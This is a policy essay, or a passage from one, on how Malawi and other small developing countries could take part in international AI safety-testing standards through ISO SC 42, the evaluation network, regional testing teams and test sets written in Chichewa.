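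A foreign pass mark becomes hard to avoid when a large importer writes it into law, as France did in the lamp example. For AI, this is most likely to happen in the EU. That could matter a good deal to a software company in Nairobi with German customers, but hardly at all to a hospital in Lilongwe choosing a chatbot.

Trust in certificates takes longest to build. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards, while Germany has 12,000, according to the World Bank. When customers start asking for AI certificates, they will accept those from certifiers they already know, and new certifiers will have to win recognition from one regulator at a time. The cause of this disadvantage is a lack of testing capacity, as it was for traded goods. A vote in SC 42 would make little difference, because accreditation bodies and importing governments decide whom to recognise.

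Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that language models change constantly, so a certificate for a model may soon lose its value. Certificates for organisations last longer, and a shortage of local auditors matters more for those.

Access to unreleased models is the closest AI equivalent to a satellite position. A company will work with only a limited number of outside testers, and the first ones gain experience that makes them the obvious choice next time. The company decides whom to admit, unless a law gives a regulator the right to test. Developing countries won reserved satellite positions while some frequencies were still unused and the satellite powers wanted their cooperation. AI companies want permission to sell to governments and schools, but one small country's permission is worth little to them.

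Computing power is scarce too. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6 per cent of the American total. But chips wear out, companies make more every year, and an evaluator can rent chips from abroad. Testing an existing model also takes far less computing power than training one. Early owners of computing power therefore don't shut out latecomers the way early satellite operators could.

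### Where the historical comparison fails

Some differences between AI tests and the older standards favour latecomers. Any number of countries can use the same test method, so Malawi can adopt the July guidance however many others have adopted it first. Patents matter less than in telephony, because evaluators usually publish their methods and a chatbot works without an agreed safety test. And if evaluators replace a method within months, nobody has time to build much on it.

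The grades of permanence measure how long a loss lasts, but even a short gap in safety can do serious harm. Phones using Zawgyi garbled Facebook's reporting tools for only a few years, but those years included the ethnic violence in Myanmar. If a safety test misses a scam for six months, correcting the test won't recover the savings people lost in that time.

### The case for waiting

A country with few experts could reasonably wait and adopt whatever methods survive. Roberts and Ziosi use similar reasoning when they advise ISO to keep to well-understood matters, as it has tended to do since the 1990s.

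Some past cases support waiting. ISO once tried to write standards for the internet, but the IETF's were adopted instead, so a country that had assigned its few engineers to ISO's version would have gained little. An Indian operator that waited until 2026 to buy internet addresses paid less than half the 2021 price.

Waiting is a problem because people learn standards work slowly. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in it, which is about as long as the quickest ISO projects take. IETF participants report a much longer period of 15 to 20 years.

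In October 2025, for example, ISO listed SC 42's preliminary project on collections of text for language systems. A committee can keep a preliminary item for up to 24 months, so a formal proposal is due by about October 2027. If the project then takes 18 to 36 months, ISO will publish the standard between April 2029 and October 2030. An expert who starts in January 2027 would be comfortable with the work by the middle of 2028, when the group will probably still be drafting. If her government waits for the formal proposal before hiring her, she won't be comfortable until about April 2029, when the standard may already be finished.

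Waiting is therefore sensible for the details of test methods, which will change anyway, but harmful for definitions and for training people. It could also allow companies' own methods to become the default. The World Bank urges the governments of leading economies to have their top companies agree on baseline standards and test them with a wide range of people "before markets harden around proprietary defaults".

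### Adapt, align and author

The World Bank's general advice to developing countries is to "adapt, align, author". A country with little capacity starts by adapting international standards to local conditions. As its companies and laboratories improve, it aligns its domestic rules with the international versions. The country also helps author international standards in areas where it has expertise.

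Adapting a standard is risky because local companies may use the opportunity to weaken it, and a weak rule can be hard to reverse. The World Bank therefore regards departing from international standards as a last resort. Copying a strict standard that nobody can enforce is not much better. China, India and the EU avoided both problems with vehicle emissions by tightening their limits in stages. A regulator in Malawi could do the same with AI, for example by requiring tests only for medical chatbots at first.

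The World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?* describes countries that "eventually co-author" standards. As a timetable, this advice would work badly for AI, because others would have settled the definitions by the time Malawi had finished adapting and aligning. But the full World Bank report says countries should help write standards in their priority areas at every stage of development. Ethiopia, for instance, is writing standards for teff, its local grain, while adapting existing standards in other areas. Participants at a January 2026 meeting in Geneva said developing economies need ways to engage with standards for AI and other fast-moving technologies "before the rules are set", according to ISO and World Bank's *World Development Report 2025 Roundtable* (2026).

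Malawi has specialist knowledge of Chichewa, as Ethiopia does of teff. Few people elsewhere know how Malawians would phrase a harmful request or how local mobile-money scams work. Malawi could start writing test questions for AI systems now, even while it adapts foreign pass marks to what its regulator can enforce.

### How to use three experts

Suppose Malawi can pay three full-time experts, which gives it 120 hours of work a week. The table ranks their possible tasks by how much an hour is likely to achieve and suggests how to divide the time. The suggested hours are based on judgement.

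| Rank | Work | Hours a week | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing and running tests in Chichewa | 40 | Needs nobody's permission, and few others will do it |
| 2 | Commenting on drafts from NIST and the evaluation network | 16 | A few good pages could change guidance that many evaluators use |
| 3 | Joining SC 42 | 24 | Definitions last, and every participating member has a vote |
| 4 | Working through a regional body, with a shared testing team | 36 | Small countries can combine their votes and staff |
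| 5 | Seeking entry to the evaluation network | 4 | Valuable, but the decision belongs to others |
| 6 | Building a national laboratory | 0 | Would take all three experts and probably more |

One expert would spend all her time on test data. If each question takes an hour to write and check, she could produce 500 in about three months. Scoring a model on all 500 would take 25 hours at three minutes an answer, so she could test each new version of the small models that local schools and clinics use. She could also use the results as evidence in other venues, as India did with its figures on villages.

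She should probably publish only some of the questions. In a paper for the evaluation network, Canada's institute argues for being open about methods but withholding some sensitive details, partly to keep test material out of training data. Malawi could publish 100 questions as examples and keep the other 400 for its own tests.

Commenting on drafts ranks second because it takes little time and the network's guidance has so far relied heavily on NIST's. NIST has also invited new organisations to join its AI Consortium, though it is unclear whether a Malawian university would qualify. One of the consortium's six task groups is working on a "zero draft" about AI testing, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The consortium also aims to promote American AI technology, so a foreign member should expect some drafts to suit American companies.

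In SC 42, Malawi should join only two pieces of work, the revision of the AI vocabulary and the language project. Each would take eight hours a week, for a total of 16. Regular IETF participants have reported spending six to nine. The remaining eight hours would go to finding out what people in Malawi need. According to the World Bank, standards bodies in low-income countries mostly choose their committees because of a national strategy or a direct government decision, while those in richer countries respond more to requests from industry. Malawi's experts could ask mobile-money companies and hospitals which tests they would use. ISO's sponsorship programme, which pays for some developing countries to attend meetings related to their national priorities, could cover part of the travel.

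Malawi's seat could be a token one. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion depends less on seats than on whether a country can evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build datasets and get computing power. The World Bank considers taking part worthwhile even with limited technical expertise, because a country can explain its problems and learn how others solve theirs. Cai and Guan's argument is stronger here because Malawi has only three experts, which is why test data should come first. A simple safeguard would be for Malawi to leave any working group to which it has made no written proposal after two years. That allows for the 18 months of learning and gives the expert six months to use it.

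A regional body can't vote in SC 42, but it can help its members act together. ISO asks at least five participating members to actively support a new project. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda are already participating members, and South Africa supplies one of the committee's convenors. Malawi would bring the number to five. The proposal would still need a majority in the ballot, but the five countries could decide its content before anyone else saw it.

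The same countries could share a testing team. If each of the five contributed three-fifths of a full-time expert, or 24 hours a week, the team would have three full-time evaluators. It could rent computing power and use free software such as Inspect. African regulators could send models to the team for testing, and AI companies would deal with one team instead of five. Cai and Guan also recommend that regions recognise one another's testing tools, which would save evaluators from repeating each other's work.

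A national laboratory comes last for Malawi mainly because the country is small. Lamps have to be tested where the equipment is, but an evaluator can test most AI models from a rented computer in another country. A separate laboratory would make more sense for a country that already has a large AI industry.

Countries should divide their time differently. Kenya already belongs to the evaluation network and would gain more from running models itself. Brazil could spend more time negotiating access to unreleased models, since companies want to sell there. A country with only one expert should probably write test questions, comment on the most important drafts and remain an observer in SC 42, because participating members have to vote on drafts and one person doesn't have time to read them all.

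This also depends on keeping the experts. If the expert who attends SC 42 leaves after two years, her successor needs another 18 months to become comfortable, so two people should know each working group, even if only one attends.

### Could a closed evaluation group meet the WTO's test of openness?

Only four hours a week go to seeking entry to the evaluation network, because Malawi can do little except ask to join, offer its test results and seek Kenya's support. The network doesn't appear to have published a procedure for joining, though trade law gives the network some reason to adopt one.

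If the network admits new members only by invitation, it would probably fail the WTO's openness test, as the dolphin agreement did. The network could argue that it is mainly a forum for joint testing and doesn't write standards. But *Tuna* (2012), a legal commentary on the dolphin-safe dispute, points out that a body can count as a standardising body even if it has issued only one standard and mostly does other things.

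The network could probably pass by publishing conditions that any WTO member can meet and automatically admitting every government that meets them. One condition might be having a public institute with at least three evaluators. Such a condition would still exclude many poor countries in practice, and no WTO ruling seems to have settled whether it is acceptable.

Conditions based on values would be harder to defend. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works through the OECD, welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia this year and wants to keep expanding "on the basis of shared values", according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs Summary Statement 2026* (2026). Such a group can grow quickly without being open in the WTO's sense, because the existing members judge whose values they share.

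Failing the test would do the network little harm while its guidance is voluntary. But if its members want the guidance to carry weight in trade law, the easiest way is to take it through SC 42, which any country's standards body can join. Malawi could then vote on a text it did not help write. Malawi should press for the full procedure, beginning with a working draft, because a fast-track ballot would give it little chance to change the text.

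Joining a network can be easier while it is still forming. HealthAI, an organisation that promotes safe AI in medicine, has been inviting ten "Pioneer Countries" from different regions to shape its network of health regulators from the outset. Britain joined first, then Singapore, and later India. A country that usually joins late would be an early member if its health ministry got one of those places, although only in the health sector.

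### Would wider membership slow urgent safety work?

Members of a small group can agree faster, and they may have good reason to keep some tests secret, such as tests of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) suggest dividing the international AI summits into two tracks. The core track would be for countries with advanced AI to discuss its safety with the leading companies, and the other would be for a wider group to discuss how to use AI in the public interest. Countries could qualify for the core track through their AI capabilities, their experts, their authority over leading developers or their regulations.

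The proposal concerns summits, but applying it to standards would repeat what happened with satellites and the internet, where latecomers arrived after the important decisions. It would also leave many of the people who know about local hazards out of choosing the tests. Kenya's fraud tasks were a small part of the agent test, but none of the richer members had supplied them.

The available evidence suggests that wider membership delays ISO standards only slightly. The World Bank finds that each additional participating country is associated with about three extra days. At that rate, a project would take about 45 days longer if 15 countries joined SC 42's 45 participating members, or 4 to 8 per cent of the usual 18 to 36 months. Projects also tend to finish sooner when the committee's secretariat is in a high-income country, by about as much as when 30 to 40 fewer countries participate. Both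 figures are correlations, so a particular committee could be quite different.

The evaluation network works much faster than ISO. It took about five months to go from its points of agreement in February 2026 to its finished guidance in July, so a 45-day delay would have added about 30 per cent to that time. An average can also hide a few long delays, such as those caused by newcomers reopening nearly settled questions.

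A fixed comment period would avoid most of this problem. If the network published each draft for 30 days, the delay would be 30 days however many countries replied, plus some time to read the replies. The network could keep dangerous test questions secret and still ask for comments on the method. NIST already publishes its own drafts for comment, so the network's founder has little reason to consider this impractical.

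### What if rival blocs write separate standards?

The United States, the EU and China may each end up with their own AI tests. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will keep advocating for American interests in the evaluation network, and China has founded an AI organisation outside it. A company in Nairobi might then have to pass two or three tests to sell the same product in different markets, and a small regulator would have to choose which results to believe. The South Centre warns that developing countries' priorities have already been sidelined in some cases because so many forums overlap.

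Rivalry could also help latecomers a little, because each bloc wants other countries to use its methods and may pay for training or laboratories to persuade them. Cai and Guan recommend that agreements on foreign help include clauses against lock-in. Malawi could accept a Chinese laboratory or American software, for example, if the contract let it run other tests on the same equipment and keep its own data.

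Malawi's experts can prepare for a split by storing their questions, reference answers and scoring rules in plain files that any testing program can read. Moving 500 questions from Inspect to a Chinese program might take a few days, compared with the three months it took to write them. Pass marks and certificates would be harder to transfer, since each bloc would decide for itself which to accept.
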